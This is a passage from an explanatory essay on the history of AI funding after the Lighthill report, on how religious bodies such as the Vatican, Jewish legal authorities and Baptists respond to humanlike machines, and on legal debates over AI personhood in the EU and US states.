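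In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he forecast. He was closer to the truth than the people who had promised him that an all-purpose intelligence would arrive in the 1980s. But researchers kept AI together as a single field and founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1979. His prediction about funding is a poor test of his foresight, because he gave it to the council that would decide Britain's part of that funding.

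His forecast also stopped at 2000, an odd cutoff for judging basic research. A funder who correctly expects no general intelligence for 28 years may still have good reason to support work that might lead to it in 50.

### The replies

Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic". He argued that its aim was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they had industrial uses or described how brains work. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and much of their work was finding ways round it. He also thought it irrelevant that progress had fallen short of the wilder forecasts, since a handful of scientists could hardly have matched in 25 years what evolution took a million years to produce.

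Sutherland wrote that much British work on basic AI was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that too few first-class people worked on it to justify spending, say, £1 million at once. He wanted the council instead to send young researchers to America, buy a suitable computer and support capable individuals for five to seven years.

Michie criticized how Lighthill had conducted the survey. The report thanked many people, including leading Americans such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, but Michie said that Lighthill had only read their work and had never asked for their views. Lighthill had also visited Edinburgh but, according to Michie, had not asked to see its experimental robots. Michie compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. The link between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the building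 of wind tunnels, and he thought AI needed an equivalent theory of intelligence. He rejected Sutherland's low opinion of British work and asked for an American computer.

The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him and called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mix of activities. He warned the council against treating AI as either a Bad Thing that deserved no support or a Good Thing with privileged access to money. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague, valued AI mainly for what it could teach about human thought, and his reply suggested the name "cognitive science". He left for Sussex in 1974.

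McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, replied in a 1974 journal article, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that the three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, studying how any solver, human or machine, represents information and solves problems. He also addressed the disappointment over chess. He had bet £250 that programs would play better by 1978, and said that losing would disappoint him but not surprise him much. He thought master-level play probably needed a new idea about how to represent patterns on the board, and he saw no way to set a deadline for finding one.

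McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he then asked whether the field had deserved the criticism. He thought too many researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Others had invented general schemes for intelligence and published predictions of what the schemes would achieve and by when, but the schemes had turned out to be inadequate. He asked future inventors to express their hopes more cautiously.

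AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) lists Lighthill, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy as speakers in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), McCarthy recalls pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an authority on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

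### British funding after 1973

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up because of the report. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence among academics and the research council, which lasted almost a decade. Neither gives spending figures for the years before and after, so the size of the cut is hard to judge. A 2021 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* claims that the report led to the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, but according to its next sentence, research continued at Essex and Sussex, as well as at Edinburgh.

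In a 1982 letter cited by Agar, Lighthill wrote that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. He was hardly a neutral judge. Even if he was right, a university can improve a quarrelling department by reorganising it and still have less money for basic research.

The council's successor held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" in September 1982. A month later Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, co-wrote a paper on British AI that recommended much better staffing and facilities at Edinburgh. The meeting's results became part of the Alvey Programme, a government research effort that began in 1983.

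### Did the report cause the cuts?

The Lighthill report probably contributed to the funding cuts in Britain. Researchers and funders lost confidence in the field soon after the council published it, and a negative verdict from such an eminent scientist made further grants hard to defend. But the council had commissioned the report because it already doubted the field, disliked the likely cost of American computers and was dealing with a divided department. Officials might well have cut the money without the report, though perhaps more slowly and with more argument.

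The claim that Lighthill also set off a collapse abroad is much weaker. American researchers faced a separate problem because they depended heavily on ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding work not directly related to military needs, because of Vietnam-era concern about the military's power over universities. McCarthy blames a restriction of this kind, the Mansfield Amendment, for a shift towards short-range projects. He did not think the Lighthill report had done much harm except to Britain's competitive position.

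People often call the years after the report an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. The term was an analogy with nuclear winter. It described pessimism spreading from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped. A 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates two major winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93.

Haigh accepts the later AI winter but doubts the earlier one, of the 1970s. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh allows that the few laboratories that depended on large ARPA contracts may have suffered, and suggests that their members' memoirs later made a local shortage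 look general. Membership figures don't measure funding, since students can join a society while laboratories lose grants, so they can't show what happened to British grants.

### Machine translation and the Fifth Generation

Lighthill called machine translation the most notorious disappointment in the field, citing a 1966 American review that had concluded that enormous sums had produced very little of use. The American military and other agencies had paid for this research in the 1950s and 1960s, hoping for computers that could do a human translator's work. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then sponsored a scientific panel, known as ALPAC, to investigate progress. American funding dried up after ALPAC published the review.

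Needham agreed that machine translation had failed as a technology, but he didn't think the work had been worthless. The researchers had insisted on exact procedures instead of vague descriptions, and had learned that a program must consider a sentence's meaning before it can finish analysing the grammar. If he was right, a funder who judged them only by usable translations would have missed most of what the money had bought.

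In the 1980s a promise had the opposite effect on British funding. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, aimed to build a new kind of computer for AI. ICOT, the institute in charge, had set its goals in 1980. McCarthy, writing two years before the deadline, thought some of them needed conceptual advances that nobody could schedule "with any amount of money", though he added that ICOT had recently been improving.

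According to the 2021 version of *AI winter*, the British government launched Alvey in response to the Japanese project, with £350 million. That figure overstates the revival of AI, because knowledge-based systems were only part of the programme. Alvey's rules restricted it to the United Kingdom, which did not suit American partners, and it received no funding for a second phase. McCarthy thought the officials behind Alvey and the European programme Esprit were pursuing a competitive advantage while ignoring the science it would depend on.

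Set side by side, the cases look like this:

| Case | Promise | Date attached | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Computers that do a translator's work | None that Lighthill or Haigh mentions | Sponsors set up ALPAC, which reported in 1966 | American funding dried up |
| British basic AI | An all-purpose machine intelligence | The 1980s, or 2000 for one beyond human level | The council commissioned Lighthill and published his report in 1973 | Loss of confidence for almost a decade |
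| Fifth Generation | Computers that needed advances in AI | 1992 | Britain launched Alvey in 1983 | McCarthy doubted in 1990 that money could secure every goal in time; Alvey got no second phase |

### How a promise becomes the standard of failure

A funder who compares results with promises can judge two equally good programs differently. If two laboratories each build a program that plays chess like a good club player, the funder will see a failure at the laboratory that promised to beat the masters and a success at the one that promised to find out how far a machine can get by searching ahead.

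Researchers could have avoided missed expectations by promising less, but then they might not have got the money. Haigh points out that early AI needed expensive computers, had few products to sell and relied on a handful of sponsors, so it depended on persuading them that spectacular success was close. In 1990 McCarthy gave an honest estimate that machines might need anything from five to 500 years to match people in every domain, but a research council would struggle to plan a budget around such a wide range.

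Fields that missed expectations did not always lose support. Lighthill found that automation and the study of the nervous system had also disappointed people, but he still recommended both, probably because he had other ways to judge them. He could compare an automated system with ordinary engineering, as he did with an aircraft landing system that outperformed human pilots, and he could ask psychologists whether a computer model had helped them. He did not accept basic understanding of intelligence as a goal in its own right, so he judged category B against its "coveted long-term goal" of a general-purpose program, which seemed "as remote as ever".

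Three cases can't prove that missed promises generally lead to cuts. Historians remember these episodes because funding changed sharply, and a project that missed its date but kept its grant is much less likely to become famous. Each decision also had other possible causes, including the quarrels at Edinburgh and rivalry with Japan. The ARPA laboratories don't fit the pattern because ARPA had supported them without asking for specific results, so they had few formal promises to break. Congress restricted their funding anyway because of a war.

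## How do religious bodies respond to the prospect of humanlike machines?

The funders of early AI judged it by results, but a religious body can start by asking whether a machine could ever be a person, which no result would settle. A church that believes God gives a soul to every human being and to no machine can already answer that question, and its answer does not depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives.

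Religious bodies do need some view of dates to decide when to act on that answer. They have written very little about when to expect humanlike machines, despite writing a great deal about what machines are. Catholic seminarians study philosophy and theology for at least six years, so a bishop who wants new priests to counsel people who love their chatbots has to change the syllabus long before parishes need those priests. AGI has a little over a one in four chance of arriving within six years on the invented forecast with a median of 2038.

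### The Vatican on human and artificial intelligence

The most detailed Catholic argument about machine intelligence is in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued on 28 January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval. They wrote it mainly for people who pass on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. The press focused on its calls for regulation, but Commonweal points out that much of the note is about human nature.

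The Vatican's argument begins with an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". AI researchers usually mean the ability to produce suitable answers or behaviour, however the machine arrives at them. The Vatican calls this a functional meaning and gives Turing's test as the model case. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes reason, which works through an argument step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. In its view, people exercise both through a body, among other people and in relation to God, and they learn from experiences such as illness, reconciliation or a sunset. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but can't think, because giving the right answers matches only a fraction of what human intelligence involves.

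Some claims in the Vatican's note on AI could go out of date. The Vatican describes AI as lacking a physical body, which is not true of a humanoid robot, and says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. But the note's central claim doesn't depend on engineering. In Catholic teaching, the power to understand and choose freely belongs to the soul, which forms a single nature with the body, and giving a language model arms and a camera would not give it a soul. In a footnote on AGI, the Vatican writes that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature".

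The doctrine therefore doesn't depend on when humanlike machines arrive, but it also means that nothing a machine did could count as evidence of understanding. Turing answered a similar objection to thinking machines in 1950. He thought it limited God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to an elephant. He added that people who built thinking machines would, like parents, only be providing homes for souls that God creates. A Catholic can reply that God could put souls in machines but has given no sign of doing so. That reply rests on revelation, so it will not persuade anyone who doesn't accept that revelation.

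The Vatican also rejects the functional meaning on moral grounds. If people value one another for the tasks they can perform, those who can't perform them will seem worth less. The note mentions unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering, and bases their dignity on their creation in God's image. A secular reader can share this worry, but it doesn't prove that machines lack understanding, because someone could believe both that all people have equal worth and that some machines understand.

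The Vatican describes AGI as hypothetical and gives no date for it. It thinks warnings about a threat to humanity's survival deserve serious attention, but it is more immediately concerned about malicious people misusing AI. It asks that nobody misrepresent AI as a person, that people bear ultimate responsibility for decisions they make with AI, and that no machine ever choose to take a human life. These requests apply to existing systems as much as to future ones.

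### What *Magnifica Humanitas* adds

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, so it carries more authority than a note from two departments. In a commentary with the same title, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro (2026) writes that Leo set up a commission on AI the day after he signed the encyclical. The commission's members are seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it.

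Chapter three covers AI, transhumanism and posthumanism. As *Antiqua et nova* had already defined them, transhumanists want technology to free people from their biological limits, while posthumanists expect it to change people so much that they are no longer truly human. The Vatican objects that both treat the body as an obstacle.

A Vatican department summarised the chapter in an infographic, the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). It grants that AI processes data, recognises patterns and is fast and powerful. It then lists what AI lacks:

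- AI has no consciousness.
- It does not love.
- It does not suffer.
- It is not responsible.

The list mixes different kinds of claim. A society can decide that only people are responsible for a machine's actions, but whether the machine suffers is a question of fact that no accepted test can answer. The list also comes from a teaching aid, which is likely to be blunter than an encyclical. Leo's denial that AI is a person can be read as applying only to present models. On that reading, the footnote in *Antiqua et nova* is the Vatican's clearer statement about future ones.

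The chapter's case against transhumanism is that limits make people human, or, as the infographic puts it, "a limitation is not a flaw". The Immanent Frame's *The Pope’s love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI* explains that people have bodies, relationships, feelings and a conscience, and can't have these without also being vulnerable, failing and dying. By this reasoning, a machine that imitates the results without vulnerability, failure and death has not become human. The Church is grateful for medicine, so the argument can't mean that people should keep every limitation. It depends on a distinction between healing a person and trying to escape the human condition, and the two sides will often disagree about which of these a particular treatment does.

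Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticises Pope Leo for never discussing AGI, and so he gives no date for it. He asks for retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, new kinds of taxation and a wider spread of wealth across the world. He also opposes letting AI make lethal decisions in war. The article argues that retraining suits small-scale unemployment but would be useless if AI companies automated as much work as they hope to. It also criticises him for leaving out the catastrophic risks that the Vatican had discussed a year earlier.

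The mathematician Olle Häggström is more welcoming in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He agrees that Leo misses some of the risks, but he hopes the Church will join a broad alliance against reckless AI companies. A reader replied to Transformer that nobody knows whether progress will keep accelerating or level off, and that warnings many people find exaggerated could backfire. These are reasonable grounds for not naming a date, but not good ones for leaving out AGI, because a pope can discuss a possibility without predicting it.

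### How the timing compares with *Rerum Novarum*

Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial capitalism. The earlier letter founded modern Catholic social teaching and gave the labour movement moral support, but it came late, after several generations of workers had lived through the conditions it described. When it appeared in 1891, English cotton mills had been using water-powered spinning machines for about 120 years, and Parliament had limited children's factory hours in 1833.

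Whether Leo XIV responded to AI more quickly than Leo XIII did to industrialization depends on the starting point. Leo XIV's encyclical came 70 years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which *Antiqua et nova* treats as a milestone in the origins of AI, but only three and a half years after ChatGPT. The second comparison is fairer, since few parishioners had to think about AI in 1956, whereas the mills were already changing working lives in the eighteenth century.

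However, both popes were responding mainly to technology already in use. Leo XIII had a lot of evidence about what factories did to people, which may be why his advice was useful for so long. A pope preparing people for AGI would have to write without such evidence. *Rerum Novarum* is a good precedent for speaking up about a new economy, but not for acting before it arrives.

### A golem in the prayer quorum

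Jewish law has an older discussion of artificial people, which concerns the golem, a humanlike creature that a pious scholar makes by mystical means. In *Chakham Tzvi*, his collection of answers to legal questions, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten that some communal prayers require. According to Sefaria's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?*, Ashkenazi (1656–1718) considered a golem a real possibility, because he believed that one of his ancestors, Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, had made one.

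Ashkenazi first gave an argument for counting the golem. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and stories, treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent. The works of righteous people are likewise their offspring, so a golem made by a righteous Jew might belong to the people of Israel.

Ashkenazi concluded from a Talmudic story that a golem can't count toward a quorum. In the story, the sage Rava made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to him and got no reply. Zeira realised what the man was and told him to return to dust. Ashkenazi reasoned that a golem who could complete a quorum would have been useful, and that Zeira would not have destroyed a useful creature. Ashkenazi also held that this was not murder, because he took the biblical verse on bloodshed to protect only a human being formed inside another human being.

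In this ruling, Ashkenazi infers the golem's ritual status from what one rabbi did, and its lack of protection from how it came into existence. Modern readers tend to find a theory of human nature in the ruling. Sapir (2023), for instance, attributes to Ashkenazi the belief that a golem can't replicate some aspect of humanity. Ashkenazi may have believed that, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

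The difference matters for machines that can talk. A chatbot would not give itself away by silence, as Rava's man did. But like him, it has no mother, so on Ashkenazi's reading of the verse, destroying it would not be murder, however well it spoke. Anyone who thinks a machine might have feelings should hesitate to decide how to treat it based on its origin alone.

People have continued to cite the ruling long after it was issued. In Ohr Somayach's *Ask the Rabbi #12*, a rabbi drew on it when a man from Montreal asked whether people in small communities could form a minyan in virtual reality. Halpern, in *Of Monsters and Minyans*, quotes a claim that it became required reading for ethicists and policy-makers interested in robots and clones. He suggests that a golem who comes to a synagogue should at least be invited to the refreshments. A writer in The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly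 Questions* (2025) is frustrated that Jewish discussion of AI is so often limited to the golem.

### The Conservative Jewish ruling of 2019

In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019) applied halakhah, or Jewish law, to machines that engineers were actually building. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved his ruling on 19 June 2019 by 18 votes to none. Nevins asked which principles should govern machines that make ethically important decisions, and who is responsible when a self-driving vehicle causes damage. In his summary, he says that AI may help people make momentous decisions, but a human being must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death. He also wants to maintain the boundary between human and artificial life.

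Nevins based part of his reasoning on what machines could do at the time. In a passage reprinted in Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot* (2025), he wrote that machines usually follow "if … then" rules and can neither set independent goals nor refuse orders within their normal range. He thought it as absurd to whip a self-driving vehicle as to punish a courtyard for "stealing" a goat that wandered into it. Chatbots now refuse requests every day, though only because developers trained them to. This change leaves intact his principle that people must answer for machines, but it makes his description of the machines outdated. He had sensibly limited that description with the word "currently".

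Nevins (2023) admitted in the *Jewish Standard* that the new language models had surprised even people who had thought about humanlike machines for years. He asked whether machines that produce reasonable speech could also claim to be persons. In a later lecture, described in The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*, he said that embodied experiences such as shame, joy and pain set humans apart, which is close to the Vatican's view. He advised people to concentrate on human relationships and recommended the Sabbath as a day away from phones and screens.

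An Orthodox Jewish lecture from July 2019 suggests that a community can discuss how to behave around a machine without first agreeing on what the machine is. In *Jew of the Future 3*, Rabbi Torczyner (2019) asked whether an AI could be considered human and become Jewish, and what would follow if it could not. Jewish law requires people to let their animals rest on the Sabbath, so an owner might have a duty to stop an AI from working that day even if it isn't a person.

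### Protestant, Muslim and Buddhist responses

In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The signatories expect AI to go far beyond many human abilities, but they deny that it will ever have the same worth or dignity as people, who they believe bear God's image. They also reject giving technology moral agency. A machine that outperformed every human professional would not contradict their position, because they do not base human worth on ability.

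The denomination's annual meeting passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. The delegates wanted to help shape the technology before it changed their churches and communities. They argued for acting early out of a general wish not to be late, and didn't cite a forecast.

In the same month, the central committee of the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of more than 350 Protestant, Orthodox and other churches, issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI and urged governments to regulate it. Because the council's members are so varied, they can agree on a request to governments much more easily than on the nature of the soul.

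Muslim bodies have also worked on rules for present systems. In January 2023, representatives of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and Jewish leaders signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, a set of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life had launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Companies can act on these principles, which include transparency and reliability, whether or not AGI is near. Muslim institutions also use AI. In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department introduced Virtual Ifta, an automated service that answers questions about prayer. The practical issue for such a service is which religious questions people may leave to a program, since a wrong answer about a divorce does more harm than one about the time of a prayer.

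Buddhists usually don't believe in a permanent soul, so they can't simply object that machines lack one. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness could enter a computer if the machine became a suitable physical basis for it. Other Buddhists may disagree.

Some Japanese temples have brought machines into religious life. Since 2015, priests at Kofuku-ji, a temple in Chiba, have held funerals for Aibo robot dogs whose owners could no longer get them repaired. In 2019, Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto, introduced Mindar, an android representing Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion. Mindar has a humanlike body but doesn't need intelligence, because it delivers a prepared sermon on the Heart Sutra.

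Worshippers at two temples found robot preachers less credible than human ones. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, compared people who had heard a robot with people who had heard a human preacher, using a natural experiment at a Buddhist temple and a randomised one at a Taoist temple. A follow-up online study suggested that the robots seemed less credible partly because people expect a preacher to have a mind. If so, a temple could have trouble replacing its priests with machines, even if the machines gave better sermons.

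### Religious themes in forecasts about machines

Some scholars of religion think religion has also shaped predictions about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by roboticists and futurists with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world and expect a new one soon, which the faithful will enter in purified bodies. In the technological version, people copy their minds into machines and no longer die. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity, his term for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, would come in 2045. Geraci also argued that such promises brought researchers prestige and money, which is consistent with early AI laboratories' reliance on exciting a few sponsors.

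In "Blessed by the algorithm" (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler analysed Twitter posts in which people described themselves as blessed by an algorithm, for instance because a platform had shown their work to a large audience. Many were surely joking, but the joke works because the algorithm, like a god, makes important decisions that users can neither see nor control.

Geraci's work doesn't help much in judging whether a predicted date is right. An engineer who longs for immortality may still extrapolate a trend correctly, just as an astronomer who believes in God can predict an eclipse. The work is more useful as a reason to check a forecast's evidence separately from its appeal. A reader who finds the promised future thrilling has grounds to be a little more suspicious of a date that falls within their own lifetime.

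### What if believers treat machines as persons?

A church that teaches that machines can never understand might be unprepared if its members began to treat them as persons. Surveys have found that people attribute little feeling to present systems, but in the experiment by Caviola and Allen, many participants gave up money to avoid harming a chatbot they did not believe could suffer. People's behaviour can therefore change before their stated beliefs do. A priest who knows that a chatbot has no soul still has to decide what to tell a widower who talks every night to one that imitates his late wife.

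Vatican officials observed in *Antiqua et nova* that some people had already turned to AI for companionship and that some were tempted to look to it for meaning. They warned against letting it replace relationships with God and other people. They called putting AI in God's place idolatry, and thought AI might be more seductive than the idols in the Bible, which have mouths but can't speak. On this view, a church prepares for humanlike machines by settling on firm doctrine early, because if it waited to see how convincing the machines became, it would have nothing to offer people who were already convinced.

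If a machine could suffer, a church that had taught otherwise might encourage its members to ignore the suffering, and its confidence would make the mistake harder to correct. Religious traditions have some protection against this. The Catholic *Catechism* condemns causing animals to suffer needlessly, although it does not regard them as persons, and Torczyner's question about the Sabbath also starts from the treatment of animals. A church could ask its members not to be cruel to machines, either as a precaution or because cruelty is bad for the person who practises it, without conceding that machines have souls.

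Such guidance would be more useful to a parish than another proof that machines can't think. It would also take fairly little work to write now, and it would do little harm if machines that feel never appeared.

### Has a predicted date moved any religious body?

There is no documented case of an established religious body changing its teaching, clergy training or lobbying because of a predicted arrival date. Nevins and the Vatican both said they were responding to rapid advances in AI, and the Southern Baptists wanted to avoid being late. These are reactions to the pace of change. Some religious leaders may have privately acted sooner because of a forecast, but nobody has shown this.

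In 2017 the public learned that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, had founded Way of the Future, a church for people who wanted to worship a godhead based on AI. He started it because he expected a machine far more intelligent than people, but he did not build its programme around a particular year. He closed the church a few years later.

Religious movements can act on predicted dates. In the United States, followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. The prediction failed, which gives established churches good reason to be wary of setting dates. They also usually don't need to predict when humanlike machines will arrive, because most of their advice, such as disclosing what is a machine and keeping people responsible for it, applies to systems that already exist. Clergy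 training is the main exception, since a seminary that waits for a convincingly humanlike machine before changing its courses will produce its first prepared priests at least six years later.

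## How does the law deal with machines that may or may not arrive?

If a robot injures a child, a judge must decide who pays, even if nobody agrees on what kind of thing the robot is. A church has more freedom than a court because it can teach for centuries that machines have no souls without ever applying the doctrine to a particular machine.

Lawmakers have three ways to prepare for machines that may or may not arrive. They can settle a question before the machine exists. They can leave it for judges to answer when somebody brings a real dispute. Or they can write a rule that takes effect only when a defined event happens, such as a company building AGI, so that nobody has to guess the date.

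Much of the argument is about legal personhood, the status of having legal rights and duties. A legal person can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies have this status as well as people, and legal systems can extend it to almost anything. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the examples of temples in India and a river in New Zealand. So an inner life would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to become a legal person.

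### Europe's "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules for robots. The Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens by citing Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, Prague's Golem and Karel Čapek's robots to show that people have long fantasised about intelligent machines, usually "androids with human features". A commentator in SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) was unsure whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators.

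Their main concern, though, was compensation. Under existing rules, a victim could recover damages by tracing the robot's act to a maker, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament worried that a robot learning from its own experience might do something nobody could have foreseen, leaving the victim with nobody to sue.

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study every possible solution to the problem of liability for damage caused by robots. Makers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do. A compensation fund could cover damage that no policy covered, and those who paid into it might have their own liability limited in return. Each robot could carry a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits on what the fund would pay. The last suggestion, which became famous, was that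 the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

Parliament gave no date for electronic persons, and wrote that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". The legislation it wanted soon was to cover legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, meaning up to some point between 2027 and 2032. It did not explain why it chose that period.

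The idea alarmed Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois who had published a treatise on civil robotics the year before. In a message to colleagues on SIDO's website (2018), she warned that the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy and might include legal personality for robots. She wrote an open letter against it, which more than 150 experts from 14 EU countries had signed by its launch in April 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018). RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reports 257 signatories by 8 June.

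The signatories accused Parliament of overvaluing the abilities of even the most advanced robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint that science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements" had distorted Parliament's view of robots. Cuddy's (2018) *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* reports that they called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They also argued that a robot with a status modelled on a human being's might acquire human rights, which they thought would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. Personhood, they added, would let manufacturers avoid responsibility.

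The argument about capabilities was a good one, since many humanoid robots still needed a person to steer them in 2026. The human rights argument is weaker, because legislators can choose which rights a legal person gets. For example, a company can own a factory but can't vote or marry.

The worry about manufacturers is harder to answer. An electronic person can pay damages only from money that somebody has given it. Suppose a manufacturer puts €1 million into a robot's fund and the robot does €3 million of damage. If the manufacturer owes nothing more, the victim loses €2 million. If the manufacturer has to pay the rest, the victim receives the same amount as under a rule that simply makes manufacturers pay, and the electronic person adds only paperwork.

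Lawyers at a seminar in Utrecht in May 2018 also doubted whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of person in civil law. They couldn't say when a robot "takes decisions", the ability that Parliament had used to define autonomy. Even the Game of Life, a very simple computer program, arguably takes decisions when it applies its few fixed rules. One attendee, who wrote about this on the RENFORCE Blog, left convinced that Parliament should have studied robotics much more thoroughly first, and signed the letter.

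The European Parliament had only asked the Commission to explore the idea, although some press reports made it sound like a firm plan, and nothing came of it. In its October 2020 resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, Parliament wrote that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with a system. If a victim can't trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can still make the people who create, maintain or control the risk pay for it. Parliament approved the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

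The members now preferred to focus on the operator, whom they compared to the owner of a car. If a system had several operators, the victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and the operators would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The operator of a high-risk autonomous system would have to pay even if not at fault. This would achieve most of what electronic persons were supposed to achieve, without anyone having to decide whether a robot is a person. The proposal did not become EU law in that form either. The Commission proposed a narrower directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

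It is hard to tell how much the open letter contributed to the change of mind. An expert group advising the Commission had also rejected legal personality for machines in 2019.

The 2017 resolution also shows how an early rule can target the wrong machine. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support" and treated the ability to learn as optional. Five years later, chatbots were alarming legislators, and chatbots learn from text and have no body. Parliament had already broadened its scope by 2020, when it was writing about AI systems in general, whether their activities were physical or virtual.

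### American bans on AI personhood

The American state legislatures that have decided early have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned it in 2022 and Utah in 2024, and both bans cover more than AI. Idaho's also lists animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah's includes plants, land, bodies of water and the weather. These lists suggest that the legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as about computers.

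More recent proposals concentrate on AI:

| State | Stage | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted in 2022 | No personhood for AI, animals, objects or environmental elements |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 | Government bodies may not grant or recognise personhood in AI, animals, plants, land or water, among other things |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546, filed for the 2026 session | No personhood for AI |
| Missouri | Senate bill, in committee in March 2026 | AI is nonsentient and can't own property, marry or run a company; owners or users answer for harm |
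| Kentucky | Proposed in September 2026 | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability |

Cody Maynard, the Republican representative who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, considers AI a tool and thinks "it should not have any more rights than a hammer would". Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* reports several reasons for his bill. He had heard of people trying to marry AI companions and of others asking whether these systems were sentient. He had also heard of children who harmed or killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and he wanted the companies held responsible for what their chatbots had told the children. He also feared that a company with self-driving cars would blame the AI for a crash.

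Mike Moon, the Republican senator behind the Missouri bill, had tried an AI companion called Pi and noticed that it never told him he was wrong. A clinical psychologist supported his bill at the hearing, having seen people rely on AI for friendship, mental health support and financial advice. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*.

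The Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, so the idea isn't limited to one party. It aims to confirm that AI is not a person and to stop anyone using AI to escape criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

A legislature could address sentience and liability separately, though the sponsors treat them as one problem. A company can't currently avoid a lawsuit by blaming its AI, because a court has no way to order a program to pay. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, the company is much more likely to argue that it took reasonable care or that another firm supplied the faulty part. A law stating that the car is not a person would rule out the car as a defendant, but it wouldn't defeat either argument or identify who is liable.

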